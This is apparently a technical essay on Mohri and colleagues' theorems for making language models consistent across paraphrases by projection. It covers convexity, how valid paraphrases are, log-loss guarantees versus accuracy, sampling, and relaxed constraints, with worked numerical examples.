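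Some rules of probability also form sets that aren't convex. P(A and B) must equal P(A) · P(B given A), but if a model states the three numbers separately, the rule multiplies two unknowns. The numbers can all be 0 or all be 1, but they can't all be at the midpoint, 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The rule that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 is linear, so it forms a convex set.

A change of coordinates can sometimes straighten a curved set. Mohri and colleagues square each coordinate to turn a quarter circle, the non-negative points with p₁² + p₂² = 1, into a line segment. Taking logarithms would similarly straighten the set defined by the multiplication rule, as long as no probability is zero. But any guarantee would then apply to distances between the transformed numbers, and getting closer by that measure may not improve the original probabilities.

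### Neural networks

Mohri and colleagues assume that the model class Π, the set of models the projection is allowed to return, is closed and convex. The set of all possible probability tables is convex, but the set of tables that a particular neural network can produce generally isn't.

The set of predictions a network can produce may not be convex. Suppose a network has one adjustable parameter θ, and its odds in favor of "yes" are e^θ on one question and e^(2θ) on another, so the second odds are always the square of the first. At θ = 0, both probabilities are 0.5, and as θ grows, both approach 1. An equal mixture of the predictions at θ = 0 and at a large θ gives a probability of about 0.75, or odds of about 3 to 1, on both questions. The network cannot produce this mixture, because when its odds are 3 to 1 on the first question, they must be 9 to 1 on the second, a probability of 0.9.

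We can always mix two networks by running both and choosing between their replies at random. But a real network has billions of parameters and far more possible prompts and outputs, so there may be no setting of one network's parameters that reproduces the mixture. Averaging the two networks' parameters doesn't help, because a network's outputs don't depend linearly on its parameters. The coherent set is still convex, but the part of it that the network can represent may not be, so the improvement theorem doesn't directly cover a trained network.

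### Who decides that two prompts are equivalent

The definition of an invariance mapping refers to an ideal model that nobody has, so a person or a program has to judge which prompts should get the same answer. In mathematics, such judgments can be exact. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the example that x² = (−x)² for every number. They describe the corresponding rules for language as closer to guidelines. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may correctly raise its sentiment score.

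Wording can also carry information about the person asking. Someone who writes "neighbour" when asking for the emergency number is more likely to be in Britain than someone who writes "neighbor", so a good model should give 999 a higher probability in the first case. Requiring equal distributions would exclude that model from the coherent set. The same problem arises when a doctor and a patient ask about a drug in different words and need different replies.

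Sorting prompts into groups is also difficult. If A is treated as equivalent to B, and B to C, then A and C must get the same answer, but they may differ in meaning because small shifts can add up over a chain of paraphrases. A single wrong link between two groups of ten prompts forces all twenty to share one distribution.

Some researchers deal with this by listing what a rewording must preserve. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), annotators accepted a paraphrase only if it did not add, remove or change a key entity, relation or condition, or the intent behind the answer. The list in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), written for decision scenarios, was more specific and included the numbers, the physical setting and the order of the options. Of the 285 rewritten prompts, 262 passed the checks, and the researchers found no changes of meaning in the 50 they inspected. Such a list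 is easier to apply than the usual definition of a paraphrase as another expression of the same meaning, which *SPARTA* (2025) found too broad for reliable automatic checking.

### How reliable automatic paraphrases are

Developers need thousands of equivalent prompts, so they usually have a language model write them. The quality varies a lot. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark that generates questions about scientific data, used three models to turn template questions into natural ones. The researchers checked 50 rewordings from each model by hand and judged 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's to be equivalent to the original, but only 78% of Qwen3 4B's and 62% of Gemma 3 27B's. At least 94% of each model's rewordings were fluent, so an invalid paraphrase usually still reads well.

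The results are better with filtering. Faghih and colleagues checked meaning in two ways. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether a paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model tested whether each version implied the other. They point out that many earlier studies lacked such checks and may have mistaken changes in meaning for inconsistency. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared a similar filter with human judgments on 1,072 pairs and found agreement of 96.9–98.0%, depending on the benchmark. That figure doesn't measure how often two people would agree with each other.

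People may see equivalence as a matter of degree. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude 3 Opus reworded instructions for models that grade other models' work, and human reviewers checked that the task stayed the same. Three annotators then rated the extent to which each pair of instructions required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. The researchers consider this high, but the coherence condition doesn't allow for degrees, since two prompts either share an orbit or don't.

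Automatic judges can also be lenient. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, gives an example of a paraphrase that can shift meaning, in which "standard deviation" becomes "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a correct program would usually return a different number. Yet GPT-5.4, the judge, rated none of the sampled rewordings of this type as changing the intent.

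Even a few invalid pairs can have a large effect, because projection changes a model most where its answers differ. Suppose 3% of the pairs are invalid because their two right answers differ, and the model gets both answers right in each of them. If it also contradicts itself on 10% of the valid pairs, almost a quarter of the apparent contradictions come from invalid pairs. If 22% of the pairs are invalid, the share is about three-quarters.

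Cho and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They manually checked 967 cases in which GPT-4 or one of two open-weight models seemed to break a consistency rule, and judged only 62% to be real faults. Bad rewordings were the most common cause of false alarms. One was meant to add a small spelling mistake but turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the country's "apitpul". The rewordings came from an older model, and newer ones probably do better. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software comparing the answers did not recognise that two replies both meant "unknown".

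In their experiments, Mohri and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write one paraphrase of each training question, and they don't report checking that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Grade-school mathematics problems may be easier to reword than questions about scientific data, but a changed number or a dropped condition would still change the answer. A developer who doubts that a question and its paraphrase mean the same thing can leave out that pair. Leaving it out makes the coherent set larger, so projection corrects fewer real contradictions, but the set is more likely to contain the ideal model.

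## What the improvement theorem proves and what it leaves out

If the coherent set is convex and contains the ideal model, projecting the baseline onto it brings the baseline closer to the ideal. The proof takes a few lines and follows almost directly from the Pythagorean inequality. This improvement may not make the model more useful in practice, since a model's average log loss can fall while it answers fewer questions correctly.

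### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 8 of Mohri and colleagues concerns a closed convex set C, such as the coherent set, and a model class Π that is also closed and convex. The reference model π* must belong to both. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and E stands for the average over it. Let π̂ be the projection of the baseline π₀, which is the model in both C and Π with the smallest average divergence from π₀. Then

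E[B_F(π*‖π̂)] ≤ E[B_F(π*‖π₀)] − E[B_F(π̂‖π₀)]

The left-hand side measures how far the projected model is from the ideal, and the first term on the right does the same for the baseline. The last term is, loosely speaking, the distance the projection moved the model. This term can't be negative, so the projected model is at least as close to the ideal as the baseline.

To prove this, recall that the average of a Bregman divergence over prompts is itself a Bregman divergence, so the Pythagorean inequality applies to whole models. The models in both C and Π form a closed convex set, π̂ is the projection of π₀ onto it, and π* is one of its members. Therefore

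E[B_F(π*‖π₀)] ≥ E[B_F(π*‖π̂)] + E[B_F(π̂‖π₀)]

Subtracting the last term from both sides gives the theorem. The proof doesn't require C to involve consistency. For example, if a developer knew that the ideal model never answers a "how many" question with a negative number, they could project onto the models with that property and get the same guarantee.

Mohri and colleagues define the improvement as the drop in divergence from the ideal, E[B_F(π*‖π₀)] − E[B_F(π*‖π̂)]. They prove that this improvement is at least the distance moved, E[B_F(π̂‖π₀)]. This lower bound does not contain π*, so a developer can calculate a minimum improvement without knowing the ideal model. The bound is positive unless the baseline was already in the set.

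The theorem holds for every π* in the set, including bad ones. A model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" are both coherent. Projection brings the baseline closer to both, so it can't be used to determine which is right.

### The improvement in log loss

If outputs are drawn from the ideal model, a model's KL divergence from the ideal is its average log loss minus the ideal model's own. The ideal model's loss cancels when we compare the projected model with the baseline, so the improvement in KL divergence equals the reduction in average log loss.

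In the example with two equally common wordings, the baseline gives "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and the KL projection gives 0.4 for both. The projection moves the model a distance of 0.347 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The Pythagorean inequality is an equality here, so the improvement is 0.347 nats for every coherent reference model.

We can also see this from the last step of the projection, which divides the geometric means by their sum, Z ≈ 0.707. Averaged over the two wordings, this raises the log probabilities of both "yes" and "no" by −log Z ≈ 0.347, so the log loss improves by the same amount whichever answer is correct.

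In the follow-up paper by Mohri and colleagues, only the final answers have to agree. The improvement is also 0.347 nats in that setting if 0.8 and 0.1 are the total probabilities of all texts that end in "yes".

### Estimating the improvement from the baseline

If the model class is restricted, there may be no formula for π̂, so we can't calculate the distance moved until we have found the projection. Mohri and colleagues give two lower bounds on the improvement that need only the baseline's distributions for a prompt x and its counterpart Φ(x). Both use λ(x), the share of the pair's traffic that goes to x.

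One bound applies to strongly convex generators. A generator is μ-strongly convex if B_F(p‖q) is always at least (μ/2)‖p − q‖². For negative entropy, μ is 1 if we measure ‖p − q‖ by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. A coherent model has to use a single distribution for both wordings. If the baseline's two distributions are a distance d apart, no single distribution can be close to both, because its distances to the two must add up to at least d. The best compromise has an average squared distance of λ(1 − λ)d², so the improvement is at least

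(μ/2) E[λ(x)(1 − λ(x)) ‖π₀(x) − π₀(Φ(x))‖²]

Mohri and colleagues derive this from an identity for Euclidean distance, which does not hold for the sum of absolute differences. The argument above uses only the triangle inequality, so it covers both distances. In the example, each of the two probabilities differs by 0.7, so d is 1.4 and the bound is ½ × ¼ × 1.96 = 0.245 nats.

The other bound, Corollary 25, is specific to KL divergence. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(pₖqₖ), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outputs in common. The reduction in log loss is at least

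E[2 min(λ(x), 1 − λ(x)) D²(π₀(x), π₀(Φ(x)))]

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.707 = 0.293 nats. The bound comes from splitting the projection into two steps. Replacing the two distributions with their geometric means accounts for 0.293 of the improvement. Rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1 accounts for the other 0.054, which the bound leaves out.

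For unequal traffic, the published proof has a reversed inequality, but the corollary is still true. The sum of weighted geometric means, Σ pₖ^λ qₖ^(1−λ), is a convex function of λ. It is at most 1 when λ is close to 0 or 1, and equals 1 − D² when λ is one half. Between any two points on its graph, a convex function lies on or below the straight line joining them, which gives the factor 2 min(λ, 1 − λ).

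Neither bound is always tighter. If users send the paraphrase three times as often as the original question, the improvement is 0.241 nats, the strong-convexity bound is 0.184 and the Hellinger bound is 0.146. Both bounds shrink towards zero as one wording becomes rare, because correcting a rare wording changes the average very little.

These formulas calculate a guaranteed improvement from measured inconsistency, but only for the kind of inconsistency they measure. To use them, a developer needs the two probability distributions, or good estimates of them. Counting how often the top answer changes isn't enough, because the answer can change when the distributions barely differ. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another, its top answer changes, but projecting it would reduce its log loss by only about 0.0002 nats.

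### The best guarantee against the worst case

A developer who doesn't know the ideal model might want the largest improvement guaranteed whatever the ideal is. Mohri and colleagues prove in Theorem 26 that projection achieves this. They compare the coherent models in Π by worst-case improvement, meaning the smallest improvement across all possible ideal models in Π, and show that no model does better than the projection.

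The theorem is about the two-step projection, which is the same as the direct one for the usual divergences. For the direct projection, the proof is very short. We already know that π̂ improves on the baseline by at least the distance moved, whatever the reference. Now take any other model π, and suppose that the ideal model happens to be π̂ itself. The improvement from choosing π is then

E[B_F(π̂‖π₀)] − E[B_F(π̂‖π)]

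This is less than the distance moved, so π has a worse guarantee than π̂.

Suppose that in the example we average the probabilities instead, which gives "yes" 0.45 under both wordings. The log loss then falls by 0.464 nats if "yes" is always correct and by 0.260 nats if "no" is always correct. The KL projection reduces the loss by 0.347 nats in both cases, so its worst case is better.

This criterion can be too cautious because it gives the same importance to every coherent model, however implausible. Suppose the developer has good reason to think the model understands the original wording but misreads the paraphrase. Using 0.8 for both wordings would reduce the log loss by 1.040 nats if "yes" is correct, three times as much as projection does, but would increase it by 0.752 nats if "no" is correct. Projection avoids that risk.

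### When log loss and accuracy disagree

Most users care about getting the right answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee more right answers. The table shows what the KL projection does to the example, first if "yes" is always correct and then if "no" is.

| Measure | If "yes" is correct | If "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log loss | 1.263 → 0.916 | 0.857 → 0.511 |
| Log loss on the original wording | 0.223 → 0.916 | 1.609 → 0.511 |
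| Log loss on the paraphrase | 2.303 → 0.916 | 0.105 → 0.511 |
| Mean probability of the right answer | 0.45 → 0.40 | 0.55 → 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the most likely answer | 50% → 0% | 50% → 100% |

If "yes" is correct, the baseline's most likely answer is right for the original question and wrong for the paraphrase, while the projected model's is wrong for both. If replies are sampled instead, the chance of a right answer still falls, from 45% to 40%. Yet the mean log loss falls by 0.347 nats, exactly as the theorem requires.

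The two measures conflict because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the loss by 1.386 nats, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4 increases the loss by only 0.693. This may be a good trade for a forecaster whose probabilities feed into high-stakes decisions, but the projected model is worse for a student who reads one answer and writes it down.

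If "no" is correct, log loss falls by the same 0.347 nats, but accuracy rises to 100%. So a developer can't tell from even a large guaranteed improvement whether accuracy will go up or down.

For yes-or-no questions with two equally common wordings, we can say when projection raises accuracy. If the baseline's most likely answers to the two wordings conflict, exactly one is right, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%. After projection, the two answers in each pair are either both right or both wrong, so accuracy rises if projection resolves more than half of the conflicts correctly. The KL projection keeps the answer in which the model was more confident, so accuracy rises if that answer is usually the right one.

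That is a plausible assumption about many models, but it doesn't follow from coherence. Accuracy did rise when Mohri and colleagues trained small models on grade-school mathematics. This is encouraging evidence about those models and that task, but the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy would rise.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the KL projection can even favor an answer that was not the top one under either wording. Suppose the probabilities of answers A, B and C are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 under one wording and 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60 under the other. The projection gives B a probability of about 0.72. Mohri and colleagues describe the geometric mean as having veto power, and here A and C each lose because their probability is only 0.01 under one of the wordings. If A is correct, log loss averaged over the two wordings falls by 0.607 nats, but accuracy falls from 50% to zero.

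Changing the divergence doesn't remove the problem. In the two-answer example, squared distance gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 under both wordings, so "no" is still the more likely answer. But the arithmetic mean preserves the average probability of each answer, so randomly sampled replies are right as often as before.

### Averages and individual prompts

If "yes" is correct, the log loss on the original wording rises from 0.223 to 0.916 nats. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the average over prompts. The model gets worse for people who always use the original wording and better for those who use the paraphrase. The two wordings may well come from different groups, such as native speakers and learners of a language.

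The average also depends on the assumed traffic. The projection in the example assumes that the two wordings are equally common. If "yes" is correct and more than two-thirds of the real traffic uses the original wording, the projected model has a higher average log loss than the baseline. At 90%, projection raises the average loss from 0.431 to 0.916 nats. A developer who knew the true proportions would have computed a different projection, which the theorem would have covered.

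If the model class contains every possible model, the coherence requirement and the projection both treat each orbit separately, so the theorem applies to each orbit on its own. The model can therefore get worse on some wordings of a question, but not on average over all its wordings.

This protection disappears if the model class links different questions. In a neural network, for example, the same parameters affect the answers to many unrelated prompts. Even if the network's possible predictions did form a convex set, projecting onto the coherent predictions in that set could worsen the answers to one question under every wording while improving the answers to another by more, because the theorem would guarantee an improvement only in the total.

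### Errors that all the wordings share

Projection cannot correct a mistake that a model makes in the same way under every wording. If the baseline gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 under both wordings, it is already coherent. The closest coherent model is then the baseline itself, so both the distance moved and the improvement are zero.

Projection helps little when the disagreement is small. Suppose "yes" is correct and the baseline gives it a probability of 0.2 under one wording and 0.1 under the other. The KL projection gives it about 0.14 under both. The average log loss falls from 1.956 to 1.946 nats, an improvement of about half a percent.

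The Pythagorean equality, where it holds, lets us split the baseline's divergence from the ideal into two parts:

E[B_F(π*‖π₀)] = E[B_F(π̂‖π₀)] + E[B_F(π*‖π̂)]

Projection completely removes the first part, which comes from differences between wordings, but doesn't change the second, which is the error that remains once the wordings agree. In the 0.8 and 0.1 example with "yes" correct, the total loss is 1.263 nats, of which 0.347 comes from disagreement and 0.916 from the remaining error. So even though the model badly contradicts itself, projection removes only about 27% of the loss. Statisticians similarly separate the variance of an estimate from its bias. Averaging many estimates reduces the variance but can't reduce a bias that they share.

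This is a concrete example of Huang and colleagues' point that self-improvement cannot create information the model lacks. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it however we phrase the question, adding more paraphrases will not help. The developer needs labels, new training data, or a different kind of consistency requirement that exposes the mistake.

The guarantee is weakest for the most consistent models. If ordinary paraphrases rarely change the strongest models' answers, as some recent tests suggest, projecting those models onto agreement between paraphrases can improve them only slightly, even though they may still make plenty of mistakes.

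### Repeating the projection

Repeating an exact projection does not change the model, though Mohri and colleagues' concluding statement that "iteratively increasing coherence" leads to steady improvement might suggest otherwise. After the first projection, the model is already in the coherent set, so the closest member of that set is the model itself. Its measured inconsistency is zero, which makes both lower bounds zero too.

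Several rounds can help if the requirement becomes stricter each time. For example, a developer could first allow the two "yes" probabilities to differ by 0.1, which gives 0.5 and 0.4 under squared distance, and then require them to be equal. If "yes" is correct, the first round lowers the average squared distance from the ideal to 0.61 and the second lowers it to 0.605. Requiring equality from the start would have given the same result in one round.

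To improve the model further, the developer needs a new requirement. Suppose there is a third wording, just as common as the other two, under which the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Making the first two wordings agree under KL divergence gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Making all three agree then gives about 0.61 for each. If "yes" is correct, the average log loss over the three wordings falls from 0.877 nats to 0.646 after the first step and 0.489 after the second.

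Accuracy falls before it rises. The most likely answer is right for two of the three wordings at first, for one after the first projection, and for all three after the second. A developer who stopped after the first projection would have lowered the log loss but halved the accuracy. The third wording helps because it adds evidence about the model's beliefs that further work on the first two could not have supplied.

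The theorem applies only if the ideal model satisfies each new requirement. This limits how long a developer can keep adding requirements, since the easy and obviously valid rewordings tend to come first.

### Consistency as an objective signal

Mohri and colleagues object to training a model on its own judgments because they consider those judgments biased and a possible cause of instability. Whether two distributions are equal, by contrast, is a mathematical fact that does not depend on the model's judgment.

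The theorem strengthens this argument because the two approaches rest on different assumptions. Self-judgment relies on the model's skill at recognising good answers, which Huang and colleagues emphasise. *Mind the Gap* finds that such improvement depends largely on the "generation-verification gap", which concerns how that skill compares with the model's skill at producing answers. This gap is hard to measure on a new task without labels. Projection instead requires that the ideal model be coherent, which people can often check by reading two prompts and deciding whether they mean the same thing.

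However, only the detection of a conflict is objective in this sense. Projection resolves the conflict using the model's own probabilities, which can be as biased as its judgments.

The line between the two approaches may also be less clear than Mohri and colleagues suggest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader idea of coherence. It argues that several label-free methods, including debate between models, are forms of coherence optimization, a search for a better overall mapping from contexts to behavior. It also reports that such methods can match training on correct answers, a claim about accuracy that goes beyond what Theorem 8 can support.

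The choice between projection and self-judgment depends on the developer's goal. Projection can lower average log loss even if the model identifies which of its conflicting answers is right no better than chance. Like self-judgment, it can raise accuracy only if the model does so at least slightly better than chance.

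## What happens when the assumptions hold only roughly

The improvement theorem assumes that the ideal model is coherent, that the projection uses the true frequency of every prompt, and that the projected model satisfies the requirement exactly. In practice, some paraphrases change the right answer, developers see only a sample of prompts, and training usually leaves some disagreement. Mohri and colleagues relax these assumptions one at a time in their 2025 paper. The resulting theorems still assume a convex model class, so none directly covers a neural network.

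### When the ideal model is not coherent

Theorem 9 drops the assumption that the ideal model π* belongs to the set of coherent models in the model class Π. Let ε be the average divergence of π* from its closest counterpart in that set, and let D be the distance that the projection moves the baseline, E[B_F(π̂‖π₀)]. ε is positive if two supposedly equivalent prompts have different right answers, or if Π is too small to contain the ideal model. Projection is certain to bring the baseline closer to the ideal if

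ε < (μ/2L)² D

Here μ is the strong-convexity constant of the generator F, which sets a minimum on how sharply F curves. The smoothness constant L sets a maximum by limiting the change in the gradient ∇F between any two points to at most L times the distance between them.

The proof starts with π̄, the coherent counterpart of π*. By the Pythagorean inequality, projection brings the baseline closer to π̄ by at least D. Replacing π̄ with π* changes this gain by E⟨π* − π̄, ∇F(π₀) − ∇F(π̂)⟩. Strong convexity limits the typical size of the first factor to √(2ε/μ), and smoothness limits the second to L√(2D/μ). The improvement is therefore at least D − (2L/μ)√(εD), which is positive under the stated condition.

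For squared distance, μ and L are equal, so the condition is ε < D/4. Both ε and D are squared distances, so the ideal model must be less than half as far from the coherent set as the projection moves the baseline. If it is farther away than that, the ideal model could be closer to the original baseline than to the projected one.

The condition for KL divergence is much stricter. Here μ is 1, but no finite L covers all distributions, because the gradient contains log p, which changes faster as p approaches 0. If the baseline and the projected model give every output a probability of at least α, we can use L = 1/α, and the condition becomes ε < (α/2)²D. With α = 0.1, ε has to be below 0.0025D. A language model picks each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so α can be at most 0.00001, and ε has to be below 25 trillionths of D.

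Projection can help well beyond these limits. In the earlier example, the KL projection changes "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.4 for both. If the right probabilities are a and b, projection reduces the mean divergence from the ideal by 0.347 − 0.896(a − b), so it helps when a exceeds b by less than about 0.39. For right probabilities near 0.5, Theorem 9 guarantees an improvement only if they differ by no more than about 0.04.

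If the difference is larger than 0.39, projection makes this model worse. Suppose the "paraphrase" changes the meaning, so that the right probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The baseline's mean divergence from the ideal is only 0.018, but projecting both probabilities to 0.4 raises it to 0.388. A developer without labels could not detect this, because the baseline, the projected model and D are the same as for a valid paraphrase.

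The overall damage depends on how common invalid pairs are. Suppose a model contradicts itself as above on 10% of the valid pairs and is consistent on the rest, and each invalid pair does as much harm as the one in the example. Projection then makes the model worse on average if more than about 9% of all pairs are invalid.

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, found rewordings that changed the meaning in 4 of the 129 groups (3.1%) they checked in MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark. If the same share of pairs were invalid, they would cancel about a third of the gain in this calculation. Some kinds of rewording are much riskier. In their own dataset, 7 of the 15 rewordings of logical connectives they audited (47%) were wrong.

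Invariance can also spread beyond the pairs that a developer specifies. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) trained neural networks to ignore edits to a graph that leave the right answer unchanged. The networks also became less sensitive to an edit that does change the answer, responding to it in 66.0–79.0% of cases, compared with 97.6% for networks without this training. Sensitivity to another kind of answer-changing edit was almost the same with and without the training, so a developer who tested only that kind would have missed the problem.

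### When the developer sees only a sample of prompts

No developer can list every prompt that users will send. Instead, they can collect a sample of m prompts and find the coherent model in Π with the smallest average divergence from the baseline on that sample. Call this model π̂_S. Theorem 10 limits its error in terms of ε_m, the largest gap between the sample average and the true average for any of the divergences involved. If A is the baseline's divergence from the ideal, E[B_F(π*‖π₀)], then

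E[B_F(π*‖π̂_S)] ≤ E[B_F(π*‖π̂)] + 6ε_m + A − D

where π̂ is still the projection with the true frequencies. Combining this with the original improvement theorem gives Corollary 11, which states that the improvement is at least 2D − A − 6ε_m. The corollary therefore guarantees an improvement only if 2D is greater than A + 6ε_m.

This condition is hard to meet. Even with unlimited data, when ε_m is zero, D must exceed half of the baseline's divergence from the ideal. In the 0.8 and 0.1 example, 2D is 0.693, while A is 1.263 if "yes" is always correct and 0.857 if "no" is. Corollary 11 gives no guarantee in either case, even though the exact projection improves the model by 0.347 nats in both.

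Mohri and colleagues attribute the extra term, A − D, to a mismatch between what the developer minimises (distance from the baseline) and what matters (distance from the ideal). But a shorter argument gives a bound without this term. The Pythagorean inequality also holds for averages over the sample, so on the sampled prompts π̂_S is closer to the ideal than the baseline is, by at least the distance between π̂_S and the baseline. Replacing each of the three sample averages in this inequality with the true average weakens the bound by at most ε_m. The true distance from π̂_S to the baseline can't be less than D, so the improvement is at least D − 3ε_m. This argument needs no assumptions beyond those of Theorem 10. In the example, it guarantees an improvement if ε_m is below about 0.115.

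The size of ε_m depends on the model class. If Π contains every possible model, the sample doesn't constrain π̂_S on other prompts, so it could give any coherent answers there, including absurd ones. ε_m then stays large until the sample covers nearly all the traffic. In a more restricted class, what the model does on some prompts limits what it can do on others. ε_m then typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as long as the divergences are bounded, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

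Theorem 13 gives a stronger result by comparing π̂_S with π̂ directly. Under two extra assumptions, using a sample reduces the improvement by at most

(2K/√μ) √ε_m

The proof assumes that the average divergence from the baseline is strongly convex with constant μ, and that changing a model by a small distance changes its divergence from the ideal by at most K times that distance (a Lipschitz condition). It first shows that π̂_S is at most 2ε_m further from the baseline than π̂ is. By strong convexity, the two models are then at most 2√(ε_m/μ) apart, and multiplying by K gives the bound. Because of the square root, halving the bound typically takes sixteen times as many prompts.

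Log loss does not satisfy the Lipschitz assumption if probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. The slope of −log p is −1/p, so its size is 10 at a probability of 0.1 and 1,000 at 0.001, and no single K covers every model. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this in their follow-up paper, where a related theorem needs the same assumption. They argue that the assumption holds in practice if developers limit the network's logits, the numbers it converts into probabilities. This limit makes K finite, but K can still be very large. If the logits for "yes" and "no" stay between −10 and 10, a probability can still fall to two in a billion, where the slope's size is about half a billion.

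Another option is to mix a fixed distribution into the model's predictions. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) proves that mixing in a share s of another distribution raises the log loss by at most 2s. If a developer mixes 1% of a fifty-fifty guess into the answers to yes-or-no questions, no probability can fall below 0.5%. The slope of the log loss is then at most 200, and the loss rises by at most 0.02 nats.

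Theorems 10 and 13 also assume that the developer draws the sample at random from real traffic, but paraphrases that a model generates for training aren't drawn that way. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, every training question has exactly one paraphrase, so the two versions are equally common in the training data, regardless of how often users write each one.

Such a mismatch can be serious even when the transformations never change the right answer. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) show in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* that in linear regression, averaging a model's predictions with equal weight over all transformed versions of an input can increase the error without limit if some versions are more common than others. This is consistent with the improvement theorem, because the projection weights each version by its frequency.

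Lawrence and colleagues also propose a test in which a classifier is trained to tell original inputs from transformed ones. They applied it to molecules and three-dimensional shapes, and a developer could do the same with user prompts and generated paraphrases. An accuracy near 50% would suggest that the paraphrases resemble real prompts, while an accuracy near 100% would mean that users rarely write like the paraphrases.

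### When some disagreement remains

Theorem 14 gives a minimum improvement for projection onto the relaxed set, which allows an average disagreement of up to Λ between paired prompts:

(μ/2) [√Δ − √(Λ/(2μ_J))]²

If the expression in brackets is negative, the minimum is zero. Here Δ is the squared distance from the baseline to the coherent set, and μ is again the strong-convexity constant of F. The measure of disagreement J needs a similar constant, μ_J, such that J(p, q) is at least (μ_J/2)‖p − q‖². Every model in the relaxed set is then within √(Λ/(2μ_J)) of the coherent set. The baseline starts at a distance of √Δ, so the projection must move it by at least √Δ − √(Λ/(2μ_J)).

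Suppose we measure disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Its constant μ_J is 1/4. In the 0.8 and 0.1 example, √Δ is 0.7, so the guaranteed gain is

½ (0.7 − √(2Λ))²

This is 0.245 nats at Λ = 0, about 0.032 at Λ = 0.1, and zero for Λ ≥ 0.245. The baseline's disagreement is 0.275, so projection changes nothing if the limit is 0.275 or higher.

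The actual gains can be much larger. At Λ = 0.1, the KL projection gives "yes" probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.21. The log loss falls by 0.274 nats if "yes" is always correct and by 0.215 if "no" is, compared with 0.347 in both cases under exact equality. In this example, removing just under two-thirds of the disagreement gives more than 60% of the full reduction in loss.

The theorem's minimum is lower partly because the theorem also covers ideal models that are slightly inconsistent. This makes relaxation useful when a paraphrase shifts the meaning a little. If the right probabilities of "yes" for the two phrasings are 0.75 and 0.25, the baseline's mean divergence from the ideal is 0.050. Requiring exact equality raises it to 0.151, while a limit of Λ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.014. If the right probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, both projections make the model worse, the relaxed one by 0.089 and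 the exact one by 0.370.

Developers can also replace the limit with a penalty and minimise

E[B_F(π‖π₀)] + λ E[J(π(x), π(Φ(x)))]

For every positive limit Λ, some penalty weight λ gives the same model. Conversely, for any λ, the resulting model is the projection onto the relaxed set whose limit Λ equals the disagreement that remains, because a model closer to the baseline with no more disagreement would have a lower total. So a developer can pick λ first and measure Λ afterwards.

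When a yes-or-no question has two equally common wordings, using KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon penalty with weight λ divides the gap between their log-odds by 1 + λ. A weight of about 0.87 gives the limit of 0.1 in the example, and no finite weight removes the gap completely. Mohri and colleagues' method for enforcing safety limits adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the model exceeds a limit and lowering it otherwise.

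The term that keeps the model close to the baseline is essential. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training in general as minimising expected disagreement, and without such a term, a model that always gives the same reply would score perfectly. A penalty on disagreement may also add little to simpler training. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found this for robot-control models that had already trained on paraphrased instructions.

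Partial enforcement can also save computation. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for linear regression, averaging over a selection of transformations can match the benefit of averaging over all of them, up to a constant factor. The size of the selection grows only with the logarithm of the total number of transformations.

### What a developer can measure without labels

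A developer with access to the model's probabilities can measure the baseline's disagreement, how far the model moved from the baseline, the disagreement that remains, and the smallest probabilities. Prompts not used in training are best for this, because a network's outputs may be consistent on the training pairs but inconsistent elsewhere.

The quantities ε, A and K all depend on the ideal model, so these measurements can't determine them. In the 0.8 and 0.1 example, a developer could calculate that Theorem 9 requires ε to be below 0.0009, but couldn't check whether it is. The developer also can't put an upper limit on the model's error rate, although Thomas and Thomas prove that inconsistency across valid rewordings implies a lower limit.

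Checking the pairs gives some evidence about ε. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen pairs and find that the rewording never changes the meaning, the developer can be 95% confident that it does so in less than about 3% of all pairs. Thomas and Thomas use several models to find suspicious rewordings. With a panel of four, they flag a rewording if at least three models answer the original correctly but the rewording incorrectly. This costs less than $10, but it requires the right answers to the original questions, and it could also flag a rewording that keeps the meaning if the models share a weakness.

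A developer who has correct answers for even a small random sample of prompts can more simply compare the log loss on that sample before and after projection. The difference estimates the improvement without requiring ε, μ, L or K. In the changed-meaning example, the log loss would rise by 0.370 nats on average, and a few dozen labelled prompts would usually be enough to detect this.

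## Choosing the divergence, and whether coherence is necessary

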